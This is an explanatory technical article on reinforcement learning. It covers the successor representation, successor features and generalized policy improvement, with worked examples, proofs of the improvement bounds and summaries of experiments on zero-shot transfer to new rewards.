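# Successor features, generalized policy improvement and zero-shot transfer in reinforcement learning

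## Reinforcement learning and the cost of changing the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns how to behave by acting in an environment and receiving a number, called the reward, after each step. The designers choose a reward, such as points in a game or metres walked without a fall, so that a high total goes with the behavior they want. Most methods train an agent to collect one particular reward, so changing the reward means training again. Successor features, which are stored predictions of what an agent will encounter under a given way of behaving, belong to a family of methods meant to avoid this retraining. They grew out of the successor representation, an idea from 1993.

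### States, policies and values

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. At each step the environment is in some state s (for a robot, its position and joint angles). The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent then receives the reward R(s′). A policy π gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state.

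An agent that looked only at the next reward would never cross an empty room to reach something useful on the far side. Its objective is therefore a sum over the future, in which a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to its distance in time. The value of a state under a policy is the expected size of that sum:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R(s_1)+\gamma R(s_2)+\gamma^2 R(s_3)+\dots \mid s_0=s\right]$$

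If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and if it is 1, a reward counts the same however late it comes, so the agent gains nothing by reaching it sooner. At 0.9, a reward on the tenth step is worth about 39 percent of the same reward on the first. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same expected sum with the first action fixed, so that the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on.

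Computing these numbers for a given policy goes by the name of policy evaluation. The infinite sum looks forbidding, but it has a recursive form, the Bellman equation, in which s′ is the next state and a′ the action the policy takes there:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s')+\gamma\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

Once the agent has the action values of a policy, it can do better than that policy by taking the highest-valued action in each state:

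$$\pi'(s)=\arg\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

This step is policy improvement, and Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a short proof that the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state. If the agent uses π′ for one step and π thereafter, its expected return is no lower than under π, because π′ picks the best first action. The same argument applies at each later step, and in the limit the agent follows π′ throughout. With finitely many states and actions, alternating evaluation and improvement leads to an optimal policy after finitely many rounds.

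The agent usually does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate values from experience. Temporal-difference learning does this one transition at a time, moving the old estimate a fraction η of the way toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\left[R(s')+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Replacing Q(s′, a′) in the rule with the highest action value in s′ gives Q-learning, which estimates the values of the optimal policy even when the agent follows a different policy.

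All of this assumes a table with one entry for each state and action, but no table can hold every possible camera image. Researchers therefore replace the table with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs estimated action values. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the temporal-difference error. The approach became famous in 2015 with the deep Q-network, which outscored people at various Atari games using only the screen image. Unlike updating a table entry, changing a network's weights shifts the estimates for many states at once, including the estimate that serves as the training target, so errors can compound. Murphy recounts a classic example with seven states in which the weights grow without bound, even though every reward is zero and setting all the weights to zero would give exactly the right answer. The common remedy is a target network, a second copy of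 the network that supplies the targets and changes slowly. It either stays frozen for a few episodes and then copies the current weights, or follows them as a moving average that keeps about 99.9 percent of its old value at each step. Training also samples randomly from a store of past transitions, so that successive examples are less alike.

### Two ways to pay for a new reward

An agent always moves right through four rooms in a row, A, B, C and D. Entering D ends the episode and brings a reward of 10, and there is no other reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, C is worth 10 because the reward is one step away, B is worth 9, and A is worth 8.1. Someone then moves the reward from D to C.

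A model-free agent learns values, or a policy, directly from experience and keeps no description of how the environment works. In the four rooms it stores only three numbers, 8.1, 9 and 10, and it can't tell from the 8.1 that the reward was three steps away. It therefore has to walk the rooms again to learn the new values. If η is 1, the fastest the rule allows, each update replaces the old estimate. On the first walk the agent leaves A at 8.1, because B still has its old value. It then raises B to 19, the new reward of 10 plus 0.9 times the old 10 stored for C, and drops C to 0. On the second walk A rises to 17.1 and B settles at 10. A reaches its correct value, 9, on the third walk. If η is 0.1, C's value is still above 1 after twenty walks, although it should be 0.

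Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Predictive representations*, observe more generally that a local change in the environment causes non-local changes in stored values, because each value sums reward over a long stretch of the future. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, argue that the handicap is categorical and not a matter of learning speed, because a model-free agent generally cannot respond correctly at a distant state until it has travelled from there to where the reward changed.

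A model-based agent instead learns the one-step transition probabilities and the one-step rewards. When the reward moves from D to C, it corrects two entries in its reward table. But to find the new value of A, it must chain its one-step predictions together again, from A to B, from B to C, and so on. This is trivial with four rooms. In a larger environment, the standard procedure, value iteration, sweeps repeatedly over all the states, and the work in each sweep grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With ten thousand states and four actions, each sweep takes 400 million operations. Tree search reduces the computation by looking ahead only from the current state, but the agent must search again at every decision. Small errors in a learned model also accumulate over a long chain of predictions.

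So the model-free agent has cheap decisions and expensive changes of reward, and the model-based agent has it the other way round.

### The successor representation

Policy evaluation itself contains a middle course. Write the values of all the states as a column V, the rewards as a column R, and the one-step transition probabilities under the policy as a matrix T. Adding up the expected rewards step by step gives

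$$V=TR+\gamma T^2R+\gamma^2T^3R+\dots=(T+\gamma T^2+\gamma^2T^3+\dots)\,R$$

Everything inside the parentheses concerns where the agent goes. The reward enters once, at the end. An agent can therefore work out the matrix in advance, keep it, and multiply it by whatever reward comes along:

$$M=T(I-\gamma T)^{-1},\qquad V=MR$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse is shorthand for the infinite sum. Dayan (1993) introduced this matrix as the successor representation in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. The entry M(s, s̃) is the expected discounted number of future visits to state s̃ by an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. Dayan's main question was when an agent should apply what it learns about one state to another, rather than how to replace the reward. He proposed that states should have similar representations when similar states follow them,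 and illustrated this with a navigation task. The mathematics predates his paper. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relates the matrix to the fundamental matrix of Markov chains, which appeared in Kemeny and Snell's 1961 textbook.

For the four rooms the whole representation fits in a small table, with the values under both rewards beside it.

| Starting room | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Visits to D | Value, reward of 10 in D | Value, reward of 10 in C |
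|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From A the agent reaches B on the next step, which counts in full, then C at 0.9 and D at 0.81. Multiply 0.81 by the reward of 10 in D and A is worth 8.1. Move the reward to C, multiply 0.9 by 10, and A is worth 9. The agent has not taken a step or planned a route in between, and the correct values for the other rooms come out of the same multiplication. (Some authors count the present state as a visit too. The matrix is then (I − γT)⁻¹ and the row for A reads 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729. The choice changes the bookkeeping and nothing else.)

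The agent does not need to know T to obtain M. It can learn the entries by temporal differences, with the reward replaced by an indicator that equals 1 if the agent has just arrived in s̃ and 0 otherwise:

$$M(s,\tilde{s})\leftarrow M(s,\tilde{s})+\eta\left[\mathbb{1}(s'=\tilde{s})+\gamma M(s',\tilde{s})-M(s,\tilde{s})\right]$$

Each transition now produces one error for every state in the environment instead of a single error. The update rule doesn't include rewards, so the agent can learn M before anyone specifies its task. To choose between actions, the agent keeps a version of M that also depends on the first action and multiplies it by the rewards to get action values.

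Russek and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of an old experiment with rats. Rats that have wandered through a maze without food find the way quickly once food appears, and in the 1930s and 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman and others took this as evidence that the rats had already learned the layout. The simulated agent first explored a maze at random and learned M. The researchers then repeatedly placed it at one location, where it received a reward, without letting it walk there. On the first trial back at the start, its values already indicated the shortest path. A comparison agent using ordinary temporal-difference learning had learned nothing about how to get there, even with one step of lookahead. M described a random walk, but locations near the reward have higher values even for a random walker, and one round of policy improvement turned those values into a route.

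### What the matrix leaves out

That experiment was an easy case because random exploration covers the whole maze. M describes the future under only one policy, so the values it yields are correct for that policy, not for the best policy under the new reward. If the reward is in room A, the matrix for an agent that always moves right has only zeros in that column, so the reward adds nothing to the value of B, even though an agent able to turn left would collect it in one step. Carvalho and colleagues' figures for a small maze show how strongly the policy shapes the matrix. Under a random policy, the expected discounted visits from the agent's position are 5.97 for a neighboring cell, which the agent keeps re-entering, and 0.16 for a more distant cell on the way to the goal. Under the optimal policy for that goal, the figure for the distant cell rises to 0.66, and those for cells off the shortest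 path fall to exactly 0. A matrix learned under a policy that is optimal for one task can therefore have entries near zero for states that matter in another task.

Behavior during exploration has the same influence when a neural network replaces the table. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, let simulated agents explore for 50 trials without reward and then trained them for 50 trials with a reward at the goal. Exploration that ended at the future goal helped later learning significantly more than random exploration or exploration that ended elsewhere. Experiments with rats had found a similar ordering. Although the representation is defined independently of the reward, its usefulness for a given reward depends on where the agent has been.

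A change in the environment itself is harder to adapt to. If the door between B and C is locked, an agent that tries the door from B soon corrects its row for B, but its row for A still predicts 0.9 visits to C and 0.81 to D until the agent walks from A again. When Russek and colleagues put a barrier into their maze and let the agent discover it only from the adjacent cell, the agent then headed from the start toward the barrier instead of taking the detour, whereas a fully model-based agent chose correctly. The successor representation sums individual transitions into long-run totals, and the agent cannot remove a single transition from a total.

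The matrix's size is also a problem. It has one entry for every ordered pair of states, so four rooms need 16 entries and ten thousand states need 100 million. A robot whose joint angles vary continuously has infinitely many states, so no table can list them all. Two generalizations address this. Successor features predict a short list of measured quantities instead of visits to every state, and the successor measure replaces the table with a distribution over future states.

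In both, the agent learns a prediction once and is given the reward afterwards, which is what made the four rooms easy. How well can this work in large environments, where the agent has seen only a fraction of the states and has to act well under rewards that nobody had in mind during training? And what kind of agent results if its knowledge of the world stays fixed while someone else changes its objective from moment to moment?

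## Successor features: predicted features separated from reward weights

The successor representation predicts visits to every state because any state might carry the reward, but most rewards depend on far less information. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) simulated an agent that crosses four rooms and picks up objects on its way to a goal. Each of the twelve objects is either still in place or already gone, which makes 4,096 combinations for every position in the rooms. But the reward at any step depends on only four facts: whether the agent has just walked onto an object of the first, second or third class, and whether it has reached the goal. An agent that predicts those four facts does not have to predict which combinations it will pass through. Barreto and colleagues called such predictions successor features.

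### Taking the weights out of the sum

The base features φ(s, a, s′) are a list of numbers describing one step, in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. The reward weights w are a list of the same length, giving the worth of each feature in the current task. The method assumes that the expected reward for a step is the weighted sum of its features:

$$r(s,a,s')=\phi(s,a,s')\cdot w$$

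Tasks then differ only in w. Barreto and colleagues compare this to a factory whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods vary, and to an animal that values food and water differently depending on how hungry or thirsty it is.

Writing φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the features of successive steps, and replacing each reward in the action value with its weighted sum, gives

$$\begin{aligned}Q^{\pi}(s,a)&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2r_3+\dots\right]\\&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\phi_1\cdot w+\gamma\,\phi_2\cdot w+\gamma^2\phi_3\cdot w+\dots\right]\\&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\phi_1+\gamma\phi_2+\gamma^2\phi_3+\dots\right]\cdot w\\&=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w\end{aligned}$$

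The third line follows because w is the same at every step, so it can move outside both the sum and the expectation. The remaining expectation is ψ, the list of successor features. Each entry is the expected discounted total of one base feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. The result is exact if the reward equation holds exactly.

The successor representation is the special case in which every state has its own feature, equal to 1 when the agent arrives there and 0 otherwise. Then w is the list of rewards, and ψ is a row of the matrix M. If only a few states can ever have a reward, the agent can drop the columns for the others. In the example of four rooms in a row, if the reward were known to always be in C or D, the agent could store two numbers per room instead of four.

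Any single reward fits the equation, because the designer can make that reward one of the features. But a fixed list of features covers only the rewards that are weighted sums of those features, and choosing a good list is a separate problem.

### Learning the predictions

Successor features have a Bellman equation of their own, with the base features in the place of the reward:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

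Any method that can evaluate a policy can therefore learn ψ. Temporal-difference learning does it with the familiar update:

$$\psi(s,a)\leftarrow\psi(s,a)+\eta\left[\phi(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi(s',a')-\psi(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket is now a list of errors, one for each feature. With four features, the agent in effect learns four ordinary value functions at once, each with one feature as its reward. The agent gets w separately, either from its designer or by fitting the rewards it observes.

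The action a′ need not be the one the agent takes in s′. An agent can therefore follow one policy while learning the successor features of another, and it can use a single transition to update the successor features of several policies. In a second experiment, with a simulated two-jointed arm, Barreto and colleagues used every transition to update those of four policies.

### A fork with copper and tin

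This example is small enough to work through entirely by hand. An agent starts at a fork, S, and collects metal. The two base features are the amounts of copper and tin it gets on a step, in that order. Going left from S yields (1, 0), going right yields (0, 1), and both end the episode. Going forward yields (0, 0) and leads to a second fork, M. At M, left and right yield the same as at S, and a third action, centre, yields (0.8, 0.8). All three actions at M end the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

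Policy 1 always goes left and policy 2 always goes right. For any action that ends the episode, ψ is the yield of that action. Only going forward from S requires the Bellman equation. Under policy 1, the agent gets (0, 0) now and (1, 0) one step later, so ψ is (0, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0).

| State and action | ψ, policy 1 (left) | ψ, policy 2 (right) | Value under policy 1, w = (1, 1) | Value under policy 1, w = (2, −1) |
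|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, left | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| S, right | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| S, forward | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| M, left | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| M, right | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| M, centre | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The weights are the prices of the two metals. With w = (1, 1), both sell for 1. With w = (2, −1), copper sells for 2 and the agent pays 1 to dispose of each unit of tin. The last two columns are the same ψ multiplied by each set of prices, so the agent does not have to visit either fork again.

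### Limits of a stored prediction

When both metals sell for 1, the best plan is to go forward and then take the centre, which is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 at the start. The table lists going forward at only 0.9 because ψ, like the successor representation, describes a single policy, and policy 1 turns left at M. Whatever the prices, the pair (0.9, 0) leaves out the tin that another policy would collect. An agent that picks the highest value in the table goes left or right from S, earns 1 and never reaches M. Finding better actions requires a further step that compares stored policies.

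The entries are also expected sums. Suppose an action yields two units of copper half the time and nothing otherwise. Its successor features are (1, 0), the same as for an action that always yields one unit, so an agent that must always collect something can't distinguish the two actions from their successor features.

Reward weights also cannot represent a buyer who pays 1 for a delivery containing both metals and nothing for copper or tin alone. The weights for copper and tin must both be 0, so the centre is given a value of 0 too. Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026), in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, use a variant that handles this case. For each possible list of base features, the agent stores the discounted probability of meeting that list in the future, and the reward can then be any function of the list. This requires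 an entry for every list that can occur, whereas ψ needs only one per feature.

Finally, ψ goes out of date when the environment changes, as the successor representation did when the door was locked. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) try to make the transition probabilities replaceable too. They write these probabilities as a weighted sum of known patterns, so a change in the environment can be represented by a second set of weights. On grid worlds with unseen combinations of reward and dynamics, their agent reached 93.6 percent policy accuracy, compared with 86.7 percent for a baseline using ordinary successor features. But swapping the weights corrects only the first transition exactly, because the rest of the stored sum is still based on the old dynamics. Their bound on the loss grows with the difference between the two environments.

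### Neural networks in place of the table

The features are given in the fork world, but a robot with a camera has to extract them from images. Two groups built networks for this in 2016.

*Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) used one network to turn an image into a feature vector φ and a second to predict ψ for each action from φ. Training minimized the error in predicting the reward as φ·w, the error in reconstructing the image from φ, and the Bellman error for ψ. Kulkarni and colleagues included the reconstruction error because features trained only to predict reward need not distinguish one state from another. They also kept the Bellman error from changing φ, because the network could otherwise have reduced that error by making the features trivial to predict, for instance by setting them all to zero.

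The agent did about as well as a deep Q-network in a grid maze and in a four-room map in the video game *Doom*. Kulkarni and colleagues then raised the reward at the maze's goal from 1 to 3 and let the agent update only w. Its value estimate at the far corner of the maze quickly moved to the new level. This confirmed that the arithmetic works with a learned representation, but the test was easy because the goal stayed in place and the agent didn't need to find a new route.

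Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments*, trained a simulated robot to navigate one maze from camera images, then moved it to another with different walls or a different goal. For each new maze, the robot adapted φ and ψ and learned a linear map from the new features back to the old ones. It learned the second maze about as fast as a deep Q-network that started from its own weights for the first. When the researchers returned both agents to the earlier maze in the harder pair, the successor-feature agent still reached the goal from all 50 starting positions, while the deep Q-network reached it from only 4. The successor-feature agent did better partly because it stored separate successor features for each maze. Zhang and colleagues also trained a real robot on depth images recorded in a physical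 maze, and it performed satisfactorily after the equivalent of about eight hours of experience.

*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) simplifies this design by dropping the reconstruction and training ψ only to make ψ·w match the usual target for action values. But for any one w, many lists ψ give the same product, so fitting the values well does not guarantee that each entry correctly predicts its own feature.

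The updates can also be unstable, as in ordinary value networks, because most deep versions treat the moving target φ + γψ(s′, a′) as a constant. Shrirao and colleagues instead let the gradient run through both the prediction and the target. After training on a sequence of tasks, their agent's average return was 3.38 in a four-room world, compared with 0.41 for the usual method, and 71.7 on a robot arm, compared with 38.7. Its Bellman errors were 5 to 46 times smaller. Each figure comes from only three training runs, but the gap suggests that poorly learned predictions, rather than the split between ψ and w, explain some of the weak results of earlier deep agents.

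### Earlier forms of the same split

Barreto and colleagues point out that their decomposition had appeared before under other names. General value functions, which Richard Sutton and others proposed in 2011, extend the value function from rewards to any signal an agent can measure, such as a sensor reading. Each entry of ψ is a general value function. Successor features add a criterion for choosing the signals, which should help express the rewards the agent may face.

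Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same separation to infer what reward would explain someone's observed behavior. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, the value of the behavior is the dot product of w and the behavior's expected discounted feature totals, which that field calls feature expectations. The researcher estimates these totals from demonstrations and infers w, whereas an agent with successor features already has w and uses it to compute the value.

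The closest forerunner is the 2008 work of Neville Mehta and others on variable-reward reinforcement learning. Their agent also stored policies and reused them when the weights changed. They assumed that the environment supplies both φ and w, and their agent maximized average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. Under that criterion, a single number measures how good a policy is for a task, so the agent picks one stored policy at the start and keeps it. Discounted successor features give separate values in every state, so an agent can switch between policies during the task.

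### Model-based or model-free?

An agent with successor features adapts to a new reward without new experience, as a model-based agent does. But like a model-free agent, it learns by temporal differences and never plans. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, find good reasons to call it both model-based and model-free.

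The argument for calling the method model-free is that multiplying the update for ψ by a fixed w gives the ordinary temporal-difference update for Q, with φ·w as the reward and ψ·w as the action value. Lehnert and Littman prove that if the learners of ψ and Q are both linear, start from matching estimates and see the same transitions, their values agree after every update. Successor features therefore don't help an agent learn its first task any faster, and the extra predictions are useful only when w changes.

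On the other side, a complete successor table contains a model. With the present state counted as a visit, the successor matrix is Ψ = (I − γT)⁻¹, and rearranging gives back the one-step transition probabilities:

$$T=\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(I-\Psi^{-1}\right)$$

An agent can recover every individual transition by inverting the whole table as a matrix, but not by only looking up its rows. A short list of features usually does not allow this recovery. Lehnert and Littman show that it becomes possible if the successor features that follow can be predicted from the current state's features, using one matrix per action. Learning such features amounts to learning a one-step model of how the features change, which lets the agent predict the expected reward for any sequence of actions.

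They tested the difference on two 100-cell grid mazes with different barriers and goals. An agent that reused features of this kind from the first maze often found a near-optimal route in the second from fewer observations than a model-based agent starting from scratch. An agent that reused features fitted to the first maze's action values almost never did, because those features merged cells that needed different actions in the second maze.

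Successor features in Barreto and colleagues' sense do not have to meet the extra condition, so Lehnert and Littman classify them as robust to new rewards but not to new transitions or new policies. Carvalho and colleagues make a similar distinction between a predictive model, which an agent can run forward to answer almost any question about the future, and a predictive representation, which stores the answers to certain questions in advance. The fork table is a predictive representation. It contains the yield of the centre path at M, but the entry (0.9, 0) for going forward from S does not record that forward leads to M, so an agent with only this table cannot work out what it would get by going forward and then taking the centre.

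## Generalized policy improvement: combining stored policies

Successor features by themselves only evaluate policies. When the reward weights change, an agent that has stored the successor features of several policies can calculate how well each would do at the new task, which *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls zero-shot policy evaluation. The agent still has to turn these evaluations into behavior. It could pick the policy with the highest value at the start and keep to it, but Barreto and colleagues proposed a rule that can do better and, if the stored values are exact, never does worse. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies. This is generalized policy improvement (GPI):

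$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\,\max_i\,\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w$$

The agent makes this comparison at every step, so it can follow one policy for a while and then another. Suppose it stands in a corridor with copper two steps to its left and tin three steps to its right. One stored policy walks to the copper and stops, and another does the same for the tin. Both metals sell for 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. At the start, stepping left is worth 0.9 under the copper policy and stepping right is worth 0.81 under the tin policy, so the agent goes left. Once it has the copper, the copper policy would earn nothing more, but stepping right is worth 0.66 under the tin policy, so the agent turns around. Discounted from the start, it earns 0.9 for the copper and 0.53 for the tin, or 1.43 in total. No policy can earn more here, and the stored policies earn only 0.9 and 0.81.

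GPI needs only the action values of the old policies under the new reward, however the agent obtains them. Shrirao and colleagues, for instance, apply it to their stored probabilities of meeting each list of features. Without a quick way to get these values, GPI would rarely be worth using, because evaluating ten old policies from scratch takes about as much work as ten rounds of ordinary policy iteration on the new task, which would probably give a better policy. With successor features, an agent with 250 stored policies, four actions and four features needs only 4,000 multiplications per decision.

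### The guarantee and its proof

Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state, apart from a penalty for errors in the stored values. If each estimated action value is within ε of the true one, then for every state and action

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ge\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof is easiest to follow with exact values, where ε is 0. Let Q_max be the table of the highest value for each state and action under any stored policy. This table is usually not the value function of any single policy, so it isn't obvious that an agent can achieve the values in it.

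The proof uses the Bellman backup for the combined policy π, written T^π. A backup takes any table of action values and replaces each entry with the expected reward for that step plus the discounted entry for the next state and the action π takes there. Applying it to Q_max gives

$$\begin{aligned}T^{\pi}Q_{\max}(s,a)&=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_b Q_{\max}(s',b)\right]\\&\ge\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\,Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s'))\right]\\&=Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)\end{aligned}$$

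The first line holds because π picks the action with the highest entry in Q_max. The second holds because that entry is at least as large as the value of the action policy i would take in s′. The third is the Bellman equation for policy i. Since this is true for every stored policy, and the old entry was the largest of their values, the backup never lowers an entry of Q_max.

Later backups don't lower any entry either, because raising a backup's inputs never lowers its outputs. Each backup also multiplies the largest difference between the table and Q^π by at most γ, so repeated backups converge to Q^π. Since the entries start at Q_max and never fall, Q^π is at least Q_max in every entry, which proves the theorem for exact values.

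If each estimate is off by at most ε, so is their maximum. The first backup can then lower an entry by up to (1 + γ)ε, and the bound on each later decrease is γ times the previous one. These decreases add up to at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ). The difference between the estimated and the true maximum can add another ε, for a total of at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.9 the penalty is 20 times the error, and with 0.95 it is 40 times. Ordinary policy improvement has the same penalty, but in generalized policy improvement ε is the largest error in any stored policy's values. Taking a maximum also favors overestimates, so one value that is far too high can determine the action even if all the others are accurate. Barreto and colleagues dealt with this in their experiments by continuing to train whichever stored successor features had the highest value in the current state.

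*Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) points out that the theorem also assumes a single decision maker and dynamics that stay fixed between tasks. If two robots share a task and each applies GPI separately, each robot's stored values assume that the other keeps its old policy. When both switch at once, neither set of values describes what will happen, and the proof no longer holds.

### The distance to the best policy

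Being as good as the best stored policy means little if all the stored policies are bad at the new task. A second theorem compares the combined policy with the optimal one. It assumes that each stored policy is optimal for some earlier task with weights w_j. For a new task with weights w,

$$Q^{*}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\varepsilon\right)$$

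Here Q* is the optimal action value on the new task, φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, and the minimum is reached at the earlier task whose weights are closest to the new ones. An agent should therefore do well on a task that resembles one it has already solved.

The argument bounds how much the policy for the closest earlier task can lose on the new one. Let δ be the largest difference between the two tasks' rewards on any step. With discounting, this difference changes any policy's value by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). Moving to the new task can lower the old policy's value by that much and raise the best achievable value by the same amount, so the old policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The combined policy is at least as good as the old one, apart from the error penalty. Because both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, δ is at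 most φ_max times the distance between the two weight vectors.

Nikulski and colleagues extended this theorem to tasks with different transition probabilities. Their bound reduces to the original one if the dynamics are identical, and otherwise adds two terms. The first is small if a single well-matched earlier task had dynamics close to those of the new task. The second is small only if all the stored tasks had dynamics close to those of the new task, because a misleading value from any of them can be the maximum. This second term grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), which is 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.9.

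### The fork again

The fork with copper and tin shows what GPI can miss. Policy 1 always goes left and is optimal when only copper has a price, w = (1, 0). Policy 2 always goes right and is optimal when only tin has a price, w = (0, 1). Now both metals sell for 1, so w = (1, 1).

| State and action | Value under policy 1 | Value under policy 2 | Higher of the two | Value under the combined policy |
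|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S, right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S, forward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.44 |
| M, left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M, right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M, centre | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

At M, the agent takes the centre for 1.6, although neither stored policy ever does. At S, going forward still appears to be worth only 0.9, so the agent goes left or right and earns 1 instead of the 1.44 available through M. (The two policies happen to have identical values at these prices, so either one alone would have led to the same choices. The corridor is the better example of what a second policy adds.)

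The agent misses the better route because each entry in the table is the value of taking one action and then following a stored policy, which allows for only one departure from that policy. The route through M needs two, since neither policy goes forward at S or takes the centre at M. The combined policy would take the centre at M, but the stored values don't reflect this because they were computed before that policy existed.

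Evaluating the combined policy solves the problem here. Its successor features for going forward from S are 0.9 × (0.8, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.72), worth 1.44, so the agent goes forward after one more round of improvement. This is ordinary policy iteration, and it requires further learning from new experience or stored transitions. The agent no longer needs policies 1 and 2 at the current prices, because the combined policy is at least as good as both in every state, but they may still be useful at other prices.

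To compare the loss with the second theorem, we have to measure it in action values, which take the first action as given. The last column of the table already contains the optimal action values for every row. The mistake is in the choice at S, so it only affects the action value of a step that leads to S. If we add an entrance state whose only action gives no reward and leads to S, the optimal value of entering is 0.9 × 1.44 = 1.296, while the combined policy gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, a shortfall of about 0.40.

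For the bound, the longest feature vector is (0.8, 0.8), with length 1.13, and the distance from (1, 1) to either trained weight vector is 1. With exact values, the bound is 20 × 1.13 × 1, about 22.6. No policy in this world can earn more than 1.6, so the bound rules out no possible result. A better choice of comparison task lowers the bound only to 16.5, because policy 1 stays optimal until tin is worth a quarter as much as copper, and the closest weights for which it is optimal are 0.73 away from (1, 1).

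Most of this looseness comes from the factor 2/(1 − γ), which allows for the rewards of the two tasks differing by the maximum amount on every step forever. In the fork world, the agent collects metal once and the episode ends. The theorem shows that the guaranteed loss shrinks to zero as the new weights approach trained ones, but the bound is little help in predicting how well an agent will do on a task further from those it trained on.

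### Looking further ahead

*Multi-Step Generalized Policy Improvement by Leveraging Approximate Models* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) corrects the short lookahead directly by also giving the agent a learned one-step model. The agent uses the model to plan h steps ahead and applies GPI to the states it could reach in those h steps. With h = 0 this is ordinary GPI. In the fork world, h = 1 is enough. The model predicts that going forward leads to M, where the highest stored value is 1.6, so going forward is worth 1.44.

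Planning h steps ahead also multiplies the effect of errors in the stored values by γ^h. At a discount factor of 0.9, ten steps reduce it to about 35 percent, although errors in the model accumulate over the same steps. Alegre and colleagues tested this trade-off by adding random noise to the successor features in a four-room world. Ordinary GPI failed badly at every noise level, while agents that planned far enough ahead came close to their performance without noise. On a simulated robot arm that pushes a block, planning up to five steps and then using GPI outperformed planning up to 15 steps without stored values. Performance on that task dipped slightly at intermediate horizons, probably because of errors in the model. The agent now has to plan at every decision, which adds computation that successor features were meant to avoid.

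Another approach plans sequences of policies. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) also evaluates behaviors that start with one stored policy and switch to another at a random time. This would not help at the fork, because neither stored policy takes the centre, so no sequence of them does. It can help when the stored policies already contain the parts of a good plan. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) found that planned sequences of pretrained policies consistently outperformed the individual policies, especially on long tasks.

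### The first experiments

The original tests of GPI are now mainly of historical interest, since their agents stored separate successor features for each policy, while later systems use one network for all policies. The tests still isolated the rule's contribution.

In their four-room world, Barreto and colleagues changed the task every 20,000 steps by drawing a new reward at random between −1 and 1 for each of the three classes of object. They continued for 250 tasks, or five million steps. The agent was told when the task changed. It then stored its current successor features, started a new set and learned the new reward weights from the rewards it received.

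Its average return per task was more than double that of probabilistic policy reuse, a method that sometimes follows old policies that have scored well on the current task. Policy reuse had about twice the average return of Q-learning that started afresh on each task. These averages include the effects of learning during each task's 20,000 steps, so they measure faster learning as well as immediate transfer.

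A further comparison tested successor features with and without GPI. Without GPI, the agent initially outperformed policy reuse but eventually leveled off at the same performance. With GPI, it stayed ahead throughout. The split between ψ and w therefore improved early performance, while most of the lasting advantage came from combining policies.

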